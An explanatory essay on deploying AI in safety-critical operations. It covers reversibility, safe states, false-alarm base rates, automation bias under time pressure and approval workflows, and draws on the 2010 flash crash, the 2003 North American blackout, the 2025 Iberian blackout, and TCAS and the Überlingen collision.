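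The E-mini had just reached its lowest price of the day when trading paused for five seconds. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades could go through, according to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010). After trading resumed, the E-mini rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

CME says the pause drew buyers back and led to the rebound. That is plausible, since the pause broke the chain of automatic sales and gave buyers time to place orders. But CME was assessing its own safeguard four days after the crash, and the price might have recovered anyway. Five seconds was far too short for anyone to diagnose the crash, so if the pause helped, it did so by stopping trades long enough for buyers to return, without anyone having to know the cause.

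The pause also didn't protect everything connected to the E-mini. More than two minutes after it, shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell to one cent. The New York Stock Exchange had already restricted trading in Accenture, but CME Group reports that orders moved to other exchanges, which may not have been following the same rule. Wider trading halts required a fall of at least 10 per cent, and the Dow's fall stopped just short of that.

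### What "undo" means

Reversibility is whether people can undo an action's effects before it causes harm, and what that would take. "Undo" has several everyday meanings.

- Withdrawing a command means cancelling it before it takes effect. A trader can cancel an order that nobody has filled, and an operator can cancel a signal to open a valve if the valve hasn't moved.
- Restoring a physical state means returning the equipment and its contents to their earlier condition. An operator closes the valve and pumps the spilled liquid back into the tank.
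- Repairing harm means making up for damage that has already happened, for instance by cleaning a polluted river or compensating people who live beside it.

Repairing the harm an action caused doesn't make the action reversible, because the harm has already happened. Being able to withdraw a command also doesn't help much if the command takes effect in a few milliseconds.

The same command can be reversible in one place and irreversible in another. A valve between two water tanks may be easy to close again, and a pump can return the water. If the valve vents toxic gas, closing it does not recover the gas already drifting downwind. Doctors can treat some of the people who breathe it, and courts can award damages, but any deaths are permanent.

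A plant shutdown is usually reversible, but restarting is slow and expensive. Operators may need days to inspect the equipment, reheat it and bring the process back to a steady condition. The owners lose production and perhaps the batch in the pipes. Preventing an explosion justifies those losses, but the owners would soon switch off an AI that shut the plant down every week on a false alarm.

Restarting an entire grid is harder because most power stations need electricity to start. After the Iberian blackout, operators began with hydropower plants that could start without outside power, a procedure called a black start. Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2200 MW power production loss* puts the start of restoration at 12:44, 11 minutes after the collapse. But some of the first attempts failed and several lines repeatedly disconnected, according to Power Peak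 Digest. By 15:30 Spain had eight islands of restored power, which operators had to expand and join. They finished restoring Portugal's transmission system at 00:22 and Spain's at 04:00.

Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, reported that by 07:00 customers in Spain were receiving 99.95 per cent of the electricity they needed. The grid's physical state was therefore reversible, but restoring it took more than 2,000 times as long as the final 24-second cascade. Restoration at 04:00 would have been too late for a patient at home whose breathing machine had a two-hour battery.

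Software and financial records are often easier to reverse than physical processes. No authority can cancel a gas release, for example. In one of Safin and Balta's examples, an agent creates a pending case note, which an official can correct before submitting it. After the flash crash, Nasdaq said it would cancel all trades more than 60 per cent away from the market price.

Even software changes can be harder to reverse than they seem. Zheng and colleagues class an AI coding agent's changes to a source-control repository, which stores past versions of a program, as reversible. The program's text can be restored, but restoring it undoes an error only if the old version is safe in the current system. Knight's staff went back to an earlier version on seven servers and made the fault worse because the rest of the system had changed.

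### Safe states

If people can't undo an action in time, the next best option may be to put the system in a safe state, where it can remain without danger. An electric heater's safe state is "off", and anyone can pull the plug without first understanding the fault. Knight's router also had a simple safe state, disconnection from the market, but that would still have left the firm with the positions from trades it had already made.

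For other systems, switching off is dangerous or is not enough to make them safe. A nuclear reactor continues to produce heat after its chain reaction stops, so it is safe only if it is also cooled. If an aluminium smelter loses power for several hours, the molten metal can solidify inside its cells and ruin them.

An aircraft in flight can reach a safe state only by landing and stopping, which takes a long series of correct actions. Cutting the engines would leave the pilots with less time and fewer places to land. Switching off an AI that was flying the aircraft would help only if a pilot or another control system could take over at once. If a pilot took over, the time budget would have to include the time they needed to find out what the aircraft was doing.

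Switching off an AI is also different from switching off the equipment it controls. If the tank's AI stops working, the motor drive may keep the last speed it received, and the tank will still overflow if that speed was too high. The engineers have to choose in advance what the pump does when the AI stops sending commands, such as stopping or returning to the conventional controller.

An action that is safe for one component may be unsafe for the system around it. Disconnecting a generator from a grid when the voltage is too high protects the generator, but when enough generators in Spain disconnected within a few seconds, the country lost power.

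### Small steps that add up

A series of reversible actions can have an irreversible result. Suppose an AI decides each day how much corrosion inhibitor, a protective chemical, to add to the liquid in a pipeline. The pipe's wall is 10 millimetres thick, and the pipe would burst if the wall thinned to 6. If the AI sets the dose slightly too low and the wall loses 0.02 millimetres a day, the pipe will burst after 200 days. An operator can raise the next day's dose at any point before then, but this won't restore the metal already lost.

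A slow failure gives people time to respond only if someone looks for it often enough. The time budget in this invented example is more than six months, but if inspectors measure the wall only once a year, they may not notice the problem until it is too late.

Reviewing each action separately can miss the problem. Knight's 4 million trades involved 397 million shares, an average of about 100 each. A supervisor who checked any one of them would probably have seen nothing odd. The SEC pointed to the lack of a control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. The E-mini had a similar gap because CME Group capped a single ordinary order at 2,000 contracts but let traders enter several. The half-second fall before the pause came from sales of only 1,100 contracts, spread among several sellers.

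The accumulated steps can even be good decisions at the time. Before the Iberian blackout, Spanish operators disconnected some shunt reactors because the voltage was too low during a series of power oscillations. French and Spanish operators then took measures that damped the oscillations but also raised the voltage, which was still within its permitted range. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) attributes the collapse to many interacting factors, including the oscillations and gaps in voltage control. The operators could have reversed any of their own measures, given enough time.

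An operating limit on each action therefore needs to be paired with a limit on the total, such as a minimum weekly dose of inhibitor or a maximum value of shares traded in a minute. Speed determines which other protections can work. People can correct slow errors if they check often enough, and they can repair fast but reversible ones afterward. A fast, irreversible action needs protection in place before it begins, such as a person's approval, an operating limit or an interlock.

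| | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast: harm can occur before people respond** | A relay disconnects a healthy power line, and operators reconnect it | A valve opens and releases toxic gas towards nearby homes |
| **Slow: people have time to respond if they notice** | The tank's level drifts down to seven metres, and the operator speeds up the pump | Too little corrosion inhibitor thins a pipe's wall over 200 days |

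## AI that informs human operators

An AI that only informs operators affects a plant by changing what they believe, so a wrong output does harm when someone acts on it or fails to act because of it. Power companies, refineries and nuclear plants already use AI this way for several jobs.

- Predicting equipment failure. A model compares a machine's temperature, vibration and repair history with those of machines that later broke down. CISA gives the example of a fictional generator whose owner wants 30 days' warning.
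- Detecting anomalies. A model learns what a plant's normal readings look like and flags departures from them.
- Predicting or ranking alarms. Software forecasts which alarms are about to sound, or puts the most urgent ones at the top of the operator's list.
- Forecasting load. A model predicts how much electricity customers will use, which helps a power company decide which generators to run. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, puts the savings from forecasting at up to $100,000 an hour.
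- Searching and summarising documents. A language model answers a typed question from manuals, regulations and maintenance records.

Regulators are still finding out where these systems are used. In September 2026, New York's utility regulator ordered electric, gas and water companies to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. The regulator already knew of models that predict outages and software that checks drone data for vegetation near power lines. Its concerns included "hallucinations" (plausible but false outputs) and a growing dependency on AI.

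### A document assistant and an alarm predictor

The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025) describes Neutron Enterprise, a document search tool that the startup Atomic Canyon built for Diablo Canyon, California's last working nuclear plant. The plant's owner, PG&E, estimates that its staff spend 15,000 hours a year looking things up. The first users could search only public regulatory documents, but PG&E planned to add the plant's own instructions and reports later in 2025.

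Neutron can read the documents PG&E gives it and write answers and short summaries. It runs on processors at the plant, without cloud access, so that sensitive documents stay on site. It can't operate the reactor or alter the documents it searches, so any error in a summary leaves the original instruction unchanged. PG&E calls the tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker".

In August 2026 Atomic Canyon offered a related tool, NIVA, to the whole US nuclear fleet. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes two assistants, one for regulations and technical reports and one for records of past operating experience. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026) quotes IEEE Spectrum, which found that AI companies had offered their products to nearly all 94 US reactors, that most had accepted, and that NIVA and a competing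 product "report to humans" and stay away from plant operations. Atomic Canyon is also developing a troubleshooting assistant, which will be informing operators if it explains a fault but making a recommendation if it tells a technician which part to replace.

In the other example, TotalEnergies is testing Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at its Port Arthur refinery in Texas, on a unit that breaks heavy oil down into lighter products and solid coke. The software reads data from the refinery's control systems and shows its predictions on dashboards. Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* reports that the software predicted five dips in steam pressure, an average of 12 minutes ahead. The operators then cut non-critical demand themselves.

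The assistant is part of the same Honeywell product that controls the plant, so it has far more contact with live equipment than Neutron does. Its warnings can be shorter than 12 minutes. Industry EMEA's *AI Assistant Predicts Industrial Alarms Before Occurrence* gives a range of about 5 to 10 minutes for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. The refinery's general manager said cautiously in Honeywell (2025) that the software "could contribute to safer operations". Five correct forecasts show that it can work, but operators would also need to know how many dips it missed and how many it wrongly predicted to judge how far to trust it.

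### A hundred false alarms for each true one

False alarms can far outnumber true ones even when a detector is very accurate, because serious faults are rare. Suppose a model checks a pump every hour, and one reading in 10,000 shows a true fault, or about one every 14 months. The model detects 99 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of healthy readings. On average, those 10,000 readings produce about 100 false alarms and one true alarm.

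| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 |
| No fault | 99.99 | 9,899.01 | 9,999 |
| Total | 100.98 | 9,899.02 | 10,000 |

There are about 100 false alarms for each true one, so the chance that any given alarm is real is 0.99 ÷ 100.98, or slightly under 1 per cent. An operator who dismisses every alarm will be right 99 times in 100, but will ignore the one real fault. Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because a broken model that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.99 per cent of readings, while the working model is right on only 99 per cent.

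One pump produces a false alarm about every four days, which staff can easily check. But a plant with 500 such machines would get five false alarms an hour. If each took half an hour to investigate, the plant would need two or three people on duty around the clock just to investigate them. CISA warns that alarm errors distract operators and can lead to further human error. In its fictional generator project, false alarms must be rare and come with enough context to act on.

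Engineers can make the model less sensitive. If that cut false alarms to 0.1 per cent of healthy readings and detection to 90 per cent of faults, there would be about 11 false alarms for each true one, but the model would miss one fault in ten. Adding a second check that works differently is often better. If a separate vibration sensor also has a 1 per cent false alarm rate and a 99 per cent detection rate, and the operator hears an alarm only when both checks agree, false alarms fall to about one for each true one and the pair still detects 98 per cent of faults. As with the tank's float switch, this works only if the two checks don't share a sensor or some other cause of error.

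By contrast, when the model is working and raises no alarm, the chance that the pump has a fault is only about one in a million. If the model has crashed, the operator sees the same quiet screen, but the chance of a fault is one in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

### The silent alarm failure of August 2003

On 14 August 2003, control room operators at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company, lost their alarms without knowing it, according to the official investigation, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*. The blackout that followed cut off 50 million people in eight US states and Canada (The Register, 2004). The alarm software, part of a control system FirstEnergy had installed in 1995, was not AI, but its failure shows what can happen when people lose a system they rely on for information.

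| Time | On the grid and in the computers | In the control room |
|---|---|---|
| 14:14 | The alarm program stalls while processing one event | Alarms stop, and no message tells the operators |
| 14:27 | A line shared with a neighbouring company, AEP, touches a tree, disconnects and reconnects | AEP phones at 14:32, but the operators have no alarm for the event and don't pursue it |
| 14:41 | The server running the alarms fails, and the stalled program moves to the backup | The system pages IT staff |
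| 14:54 | The backup fails too | The system pages IT staff again, and they don't tell the operators |
| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and stays disconnected | The operators don't notice |
| 15:08 | IT staff restart the server, but the alarms remain frozen | IT staff don't ask whether the alarms work |
| 15:19 | AEP's technician confirms the 14:27 event | AEP phones again, and an operator replies that he has no alarms and so sees no problem |
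| 15:32 | Another major line touches a tree and disconnects | Power plants and other control centres soon phone about disturbances |
| 15:41 | The line shared with AEP disconnects for good | At 15:42 an operator tells IT staff that something is "seriously sick" |
| 16:06 | A further line, now badly overloaded, disconnects and sets off the wider cascade | The operators have never declared an emergency |

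FirstEnergy's staff took 88 minutes to recognise the failure. For most of that time the control system was still collecting valid measurements, and the operators could have used it to control the grid. They could have paged through its many displays to check each line by hand, but they had no reason to think they needed to. The paper charts on the wall were misleading too. When both servers were down, the charts kept scrolling and their pens drew flat lines at the last value received. The investigators found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

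The operators treated the lack of alarms as evidence that the callers were wrong, which would have been reasonable if the alarms had been working. An independent warning is of little use if operators judge it by whether it agrees with a broken alarm system.

Investigators differed over how much to blame the software. The Task Force counted the computer failures, along with the trees, among the most important causes. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, refused in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) to list "the alarm processor failed" as a cause, and blamed the decisions and inaction of people and organisations. A lot of evidence supports NERC's view. FirstEnergy had let trees grow into its lines, hadn't trained its operators on a simulator and had no alarm to tell them that the alarms had failed. The software still mattered, and these findings explain why nothing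 else compensated when it stopped.

The operators also had the authority to prevent the cascade. The Task Force's modelling indicates that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41 would have kept the last line from disconnecting. By 15:46 the only remaining option was to drop at least 1,500 megawatts of demand, and even that may have been too late. The slow part of the failure had given the operators more than an hour to act, but most of that time had passed before they noticed anything.

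### What a filter hides

A filter can reduce the number of alarms, but people can't respond to what it hides, as with the airliner's delayed fire bell. The same blackout shows how this can go wrong even when the data arrive intact.

The Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO) coordinated reliability across FirstEnergy's region. At 15:05 its computers received signals showing that FirstEnergy's first major line had disconnected. But MISO's software displayed them as changes to individual circuit breakers, and staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to. The line wasn't on MISO's list of key locations to monitor. Staff discovered the loss that evening, when they went through the breaker log after the blackout.

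MISO had another tool that should have warned of the danger, a program that estimates the state of the whole grid and tests what would happen if another line failed. An analyst had switched off its automatic five-minute runs while he fixed an error. He forgot to switch them on again and went to lunch. After a colleague restored them, the program still couldn't find a solution, because its data didn't include the failure of a line elsewhere in Ohio.

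Like MISO's list, an AI that ranks alarms determines what operators see first, but its ranking is learned. Suppose the plant with 500 machines shows its operators the ten highest-ranked of about 120 alarms a day. A fault unlike any in the training data might resemble a harmless fluctuation and rank thirtieth, so operators wouldn't see it. If engineers checked a random ten of the 110 hidden alarms each day, they would have only a one in eleven chance of catching that fault, although several months of such checks could reveal that the filter is bad.

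Document search also filters what workers see. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup that if the AI fails to find something, workers can go back to searching the old way. That works when the search returns nothing, but if it returns a fluent answer that leaves out a relevant warning, the worker has no obvious reason to look further. CISA says large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

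### When people can catch the error

The usual argument for AI that informs operators is that it is safe because people make the decisions. The argument is a good one in the case of CISA's fictional generator. If the model predicts a failure in 30 days, technicians have time to check the machine themselves. A false prediction might lead the owner to replace a part too early, which wastes money but injures nobody.

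A missed failure is more dangerous, especially if the older checks no longer exist. CISA's example includes a target of cutting maintenance costs by 15 per cent. If the owner meets it by cancelling routine inspections, the absence of a warning from the model becomes the only evidence that the generator is in good condition. Staff may also lose the skill to do the inspections.

Operators at the refinery have minutes to act instead of weeks, and they can't confirm a predicted dip on the pressure gauge because the pressure hasn't fallen yet. But a false warning does little harm, since they respond by cutting only non-critical demand. If the model misses a dip, the ordinary pressure alarm can still sound, and the operators lose only the 12 minutes of extra warning. This setup is reasonably safe as long as they don't start ignoring the alarm when the model predicts no dip.

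Operators need independent information and enough time, but FirstEnergy had both and still failed. Operators also need to know when the system informing them has stopped working. A one-way data link, which CISA favours for AI outside the plant's network, doesn't help with this because it can't correct what operators believe.

Confirming that the software is running doesn't show that it works. When FirstEnergy's IT staff restarted the server at 15:08, its diagnostics showed every expected process running, but the alarms were still frozen. A learned model can fail even less visibly, because its outputs can keep looking normal while its accuracy declines. CISA calls this "drift" and notes that it can happen when a plant changes its production process and the new data no longer resemble the training data. A more useful test is to replay a recorded fault every shift and check that the warning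 reaches the operator's screen. This would have exposed FirstEnergy's frozen alarms, but it can't show whether a model will recognise a fault that nobody has recorded.

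## AI that recommends actions under time pressure

When an AI recommends an action, the operator's task changes from finding an answer to judging one. Without an AI, the operator at the tank plant looks at the level and the customers' orders and works out a new pump speed. With one, the operator sees "55 per cent" and two buttons. Checking that figure properly could mean repeating the whole calculation, which would save no time, so in practice the operator may only consider whether 55 per cent looks reasonable.

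Some advice is much quicker to check than to produce. If an AI picks out one leaking valve from 200, a technician can go and look at it. A recommended pump speed is harder to check because it depends on a forecast.

People check an AI's recommendations less carefully when they are rushed. They can't do much to speed up noticing a message or pressing a button, so they mostly save time by thinking less about the problem. Accepting a recommendation is also easier, since it takes one press, while rejecting it means coming up with another answer. Accountability can make people either more or less likely to accept advice uncritically. In a 2000 study by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, people doing a simulated flying task showed less bias towards an automated aid if they had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But if a company demands a written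 explanation only when operators reject the AI's advice, accepting it is safer for their careers.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine fails to flag. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. FirstEnergy's operators made an error of omission in 2003 while their alarms were frozen.

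Suppose a tank's level sensor sticks at six metres and the AI recommends pumping faster, but a gauge on the tank's side shows nine metres. An operator who accepts the recommendation without looking at the gauge commits an error of commission. If the AI makes no recommendation and the operator therefore never checks the gauge, the error is one of omission. But if there is no gauge or anything else to contradict the sensor, accepting the advice is a reasonable decision that turns out badly. A second sensor might prevent this, but more training wouldn't.

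People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Operators who learn to distrust an AI may avoid its errors but also lose its benefits.

### What a countdown does to experts

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology staff, most of them with over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimates on the screen. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working image-analysis model that did well on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

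One kind of DNA test needs a sample with at least 25 per cent tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 AI-supported assessments, or about 7 per cent, participants who had been right on their own switched to the AI's wrong answer. In 29 others, they switched from a wrong answer to the AI's right one. Participants therefore lost slightly more right answers than they gained by following the AI, even though it reduced the average error in their estimates, from 15.3 percentage points to 12.2 when the countdown was running.

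Right answers turned wrong equally often with and without the countdown, in 19 of 280 assessments each. But those wrong estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. With only 19 cases in each condition, the researchers didn't test whether that gap could be due to chance. They had stronger evidence that people relied on the AI more when hurried. Their statistical model treats each final estimate as a blend of the participant's earlier estimate and the AI's. The AI's weight was 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it.

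Giving an AI's wrong estimate only partial weight can still cause a serious error. Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 37 per cent and the AI estimates 10 per cent. If the pathologist gives the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41, the combined estimate is 0.59 × 37 + 0.41 × 10, or about 26 per cent, which is still above the cutoff. With a weight of 0.48, the combined estimate falls to about 24 per cent, which is below the cutoff, and the sample wrongly fails.

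The 7 per cent figure is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right, so wrong advice must overturn right answers more often than that. But nobody repeated the task without the AI, and some participants might have crossed the 25 per cent line the second time anyway, because such estimates vary.

### Effort, training and expertise

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions in an annotation task. People were less likely to correct the AI's errors if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favourably. If control room operators have to fill in a form to reject a recommendation, they could therefore reject fewer bad recommendations as well as fewer good ones.

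Findings from people reviewing annotations may not apply to people running a reactor. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies that reached opposite conclusions about automation bias. Many of those that found it used online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. When experts did tasks from their own jobs, the bias was much weaker or absent. The survey covers few such studies, and the pathologists show that experts can still be biased, but results from online workers probably overstate the problem for trained operators.

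*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy West Point with 702 members of the public from nine countries, who were of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice from either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9 per cent. In only the trials where the AI was wrong, the figures were about 8 and 18 per cent after adjusting for differences between the groups.

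Military education and experience with AI may have made the cadets more discerning, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets were also better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right. The public got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The adjustment allowed for practice scores, but it can't separate the effect of training from other differences between West Point cadets and the public. Everyone also worked under time pressure, so the experiment can't show how much it affected the results.

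Both experiments may have made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in a control room. Kahn's participants committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, and the pathologists had at least studied the same images before. Operators often see the recommendation first. A good record can also make an adviser's rare mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people failed to catch mistakes more often when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

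### Rejecting good advice

In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. If the crew had trusted the system without question, those people would have lived.

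Kahn and colleagues report that both of their groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This probably overstates the problem. The analysis included 516 cadet trials, close to the 524 expected if it counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 of the conditions). It therefore seems to include trials in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. In those trials, a cadet who kept a correct answer would count as having rejected good advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the measure is a proxy that can't distinguish distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

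More direct evidence comes from a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde, a toxic chemical. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes how 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, dealt with equipment failures there. One of four groups had an AI adviser. Many in that group ignored it and followed the on-screen procedures. Others turned to it only when they didn't have time to work through the procedures. When the AI's advice seemed to conflict with the procedures, people stopped using the AI.

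Operators who use an AI adviser only when time is short rely on it when they have the least opportunity to check it. Amazu and colleagues recommend hiding the AI's suggestion at first, so that operators use their own judgement and ask for help if they need it. That could reduce automation bias in a slow emergency, but in a fast one it would use up time the operator needs.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the same plant. It compared students who had the adviser with students who had only the on-screen procedures, 47 in all. In one scenario, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the operator had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand before the pressure fell too far.

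The adviser combined two models. A probability model built from expert knowledge diagnosed the failure and picked out the relevant steps of the procedure. A second model, trained by trial and error in simulation, proposed an exact setting for the valve. If that setting fell outside the probability model's range of reasonable settings, the screen showed only the range. This safeguard is useful because it withholds some bad advice instead of relying on a hurried operator to spot it.

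Students with the adviser reacted faster, recovered the plant sooner, kept closer to the correct settings and reported a lighter workload. But the consequences for the plant, such as shutdowns and overheating, were nearly the same in both groups. Students with the adviser also scored lower on situation awareness, an operator's knowledge of what the system is doing and what it will do next. Eye-tracking showed that they looked at the suggestions more than at the procedures. The results show that an adviser can speed people up while they understand less of what is happening, but the group comparison was exploratory and the participants were students, so the study doesn't establish how experienced operators would behave.

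### When approval becomes a formality

When an AI's recommendation has a veto window, the action goes ahead unless a person stops it in time. Suppose the tank's AI recommends a new pump speed while the operator is on the phone and doesn't respond. The pump keeps its old speed if the AI needs approval, but changes to the new one if the AI has a veto window.

Suppose the veto window lasts one minute and the operator looks at the screen once every six minutes. The operator will see only about one proposal in six before it takes effect. Even when the operator sees one in time, the window will close too soon if it takes five minutes to check whether the proposal is sound and two to decide. To guarantee time for a considered veto, the window would have to last at least 13 minutes. That is possible for the tank, which takes 25 minutes to overflow, but not for the gas-filled pressure vessel, which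 ruptures in 30 seconds.

Approval can also become a formality when there is no deadline. An operator who receives 120 recommendations an hour can spend at most 30 seconds on each, on average. If checking one takes two minutes, the operator must approve most of them unchecked or let them pile up. The operator also can't check much if the only evidence on the screen comes from the AI.

In such cases the operator's approval adds little protection. If operators catch no bad recommendations, the risk of catastrophe is the same as if the AI acted by itself, although the company can still say that a person approved every action.

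If 99 per cent of an AI's recommendations are good, a conscientious operator will accept about 99 per cent of them, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that approval is a formality. A better test of whether operators are checking the recommendations is to insert known bad ones during simulator training, at the pace of real work, and count how many the operators refuse.

Some designers want software to decide when a person's approval is necessary. *NuHF-Claw* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser for nuclear control rooms that uses language models to help operators follow emergency procedures. The adviser also simulates the operator's thinking to predict overload and estimates the probability of human error. If the combined risk crosses a threshold, a "safety gate" restricts the AI's autonomous action and requires human approval. But the gate may require an operator's judgement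 just when the software predicts that the operator is overloaded and likely to make a mistake. A second person or a simple interlock would be a stronger check at that moment.

### How TCAS times its advice

For decades, airliners have carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system whose advice pilots have too little time to check for themselves. Engineers wrote its rules by hand, so it is not a learned AI, but a fast AI adviser would put people in the same position.

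TCAS sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply with their altitude. It uses the replies to calculate how far away each aircraft is and how quickly the gap is closing. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives the approximate time until the two aircraft are closest. At cruising altitude, TCAS issues a "traffic advisory" about 48 seconds before that point, which warns the pilots to look for the other aircraft and prepare. At about 35 seconds, it issues a "resolution advisory", an instruction to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed. Both thresholds are shorter at lower altitudes, where aircraft fly more slowly and closer together.

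Two airliners approaching head-on at a combined 900 knots close a quarter of a nautical mile every second. TCAS issues a traffic advisory when they are 12 nautical miles apart, 48 seconds from meeting, and a resolution advisory at 8.75 nautical miles, 35 seconds from meeting. Aircraft that are drifting together slowly could get very close while the calculated time remained long, so TCAS also issues advisories if another aircraft at a similar altitude comes within a fixed distance.

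The standard response is to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds and climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If a pilot takes five of the 35 seconds to respond, the aircraft has 30 seconds to move and changes altitude by about 750 feet (slightly less in practice, because vertical speed takes a moment to build). The TCAS target is at least 600 feet of separation at most cruising altitudes. If the pilot takes 15 seconds to check the advice, which is reasonable caution, the aircraft moves only 500 feet, 100 feet short of that target.

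If both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio so that one crew receives an instruction to climb and the other to descend. Each instruction is safe only if the other crew doesn't do the opposite of what it was instructed to do.

### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on crossing paths at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. The Zurich controller responsible for both was working alone at two stations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled part of his collision warning system, according to the German accident investigation bureau (BFU).

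| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The controller notices the conflict and tells the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's to descend. The Tupolev is starting to descend, and the Boeing's crew follow TCAS |
| 29 | The controller, unaware of the TCAS instructions, again tells the Tupolev's crew to descend |
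| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing's crew to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their TCAS descent, but the controller doesn't take it in |
| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev's crew to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard |

The Tupolev's co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS advice was to climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Their airline's manual described air traffic control as the main protection against collisions and TCAS as a backup. The BFU found that international rules and companies' procedures for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

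The collision happened because each crew followed a different source of advice. Either source alone would probably have prevented it. If both crews had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. Without TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev passed about 1,100 feet below. Neither crew made an obvious error of judgement, given what they knew and the rules they had learned.

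Pilots therefore needed a single rule about which adviser to obey, and regulators had good reasons to choose TCAS. It coordinates the two aircraft directly, whereas the controller at Überlingen couldn't see its instructions and had a radar picture that updated only every few seconds. In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, clarified that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with the controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the conflict is over.

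TCAS still only recommends actions, except where the manufacturer connects it to the autopilot, as Airbus has on some models. But pilots now must begin following the advice within five seconds and have almost no way to check it, so in practice it is binding. They may depart from it only to avoid dangers that TCAS can't detect, such as a stall.

The quality of a system's advice matters more when operators must follow it. In the Überlingen collision, TCAS kept instructing the Boeing's crew to descend although the Tupolev was descending too. TCAS could reverse an instruction, but its reversal rules didn't trigger. Engineers corrected them in a later version, which Europe made compulsory for existing airliners only from December 2015, more than 13 years after the collision.

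### ACAS X and optimised advice

The successor to TCAS, called ACAS X, computes its advice differently. Its developers, led by MIT Lincoln Laboratory for the US Federal Aviation Administration, replaced many of the handwritten rules with a probability model of how aircraft move and a list of costs. A collision has a very high cost. An unnecessary alert, or a reversal from "climb" to "descend", has a much lower one. A computer then works out the cheapest action for every situation in the model:

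*Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)*

Here *s* is the present situation, including the aircraft's relative altitude, their vertical speeds and the time until they meet. *Q(s, a)* is the total expected cost of action *a*, which is the immediate cost, *C*, plus the average cost of what follows. To calculate that average, the computer weights the cost of each possible next situation, *s′*, by its probability, *P*, assuming that the system will then choose the action *a′* with the lowest expected cost. The computer starts with the moment when the aircraft meet and works backwards.

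With invented penalties of 10,000 points for a collision and 10 for an alert, a system might choose whichever action has the lower expected penalty. Forty seconds before two aircraft would meet, waiting carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision (1 point) and a 30 per cent chance of needing an alert later (3 points). An immediate alert adds at least 10 points, so the system waits. At 25 seconds, with the aircraft still converging, waiting carries a 1 in 200 chance of a collision (50 points). The system now issues the alert, because doing so adds 10 points and leaves only a 1 in 5,000 chance of a collision (2 points).

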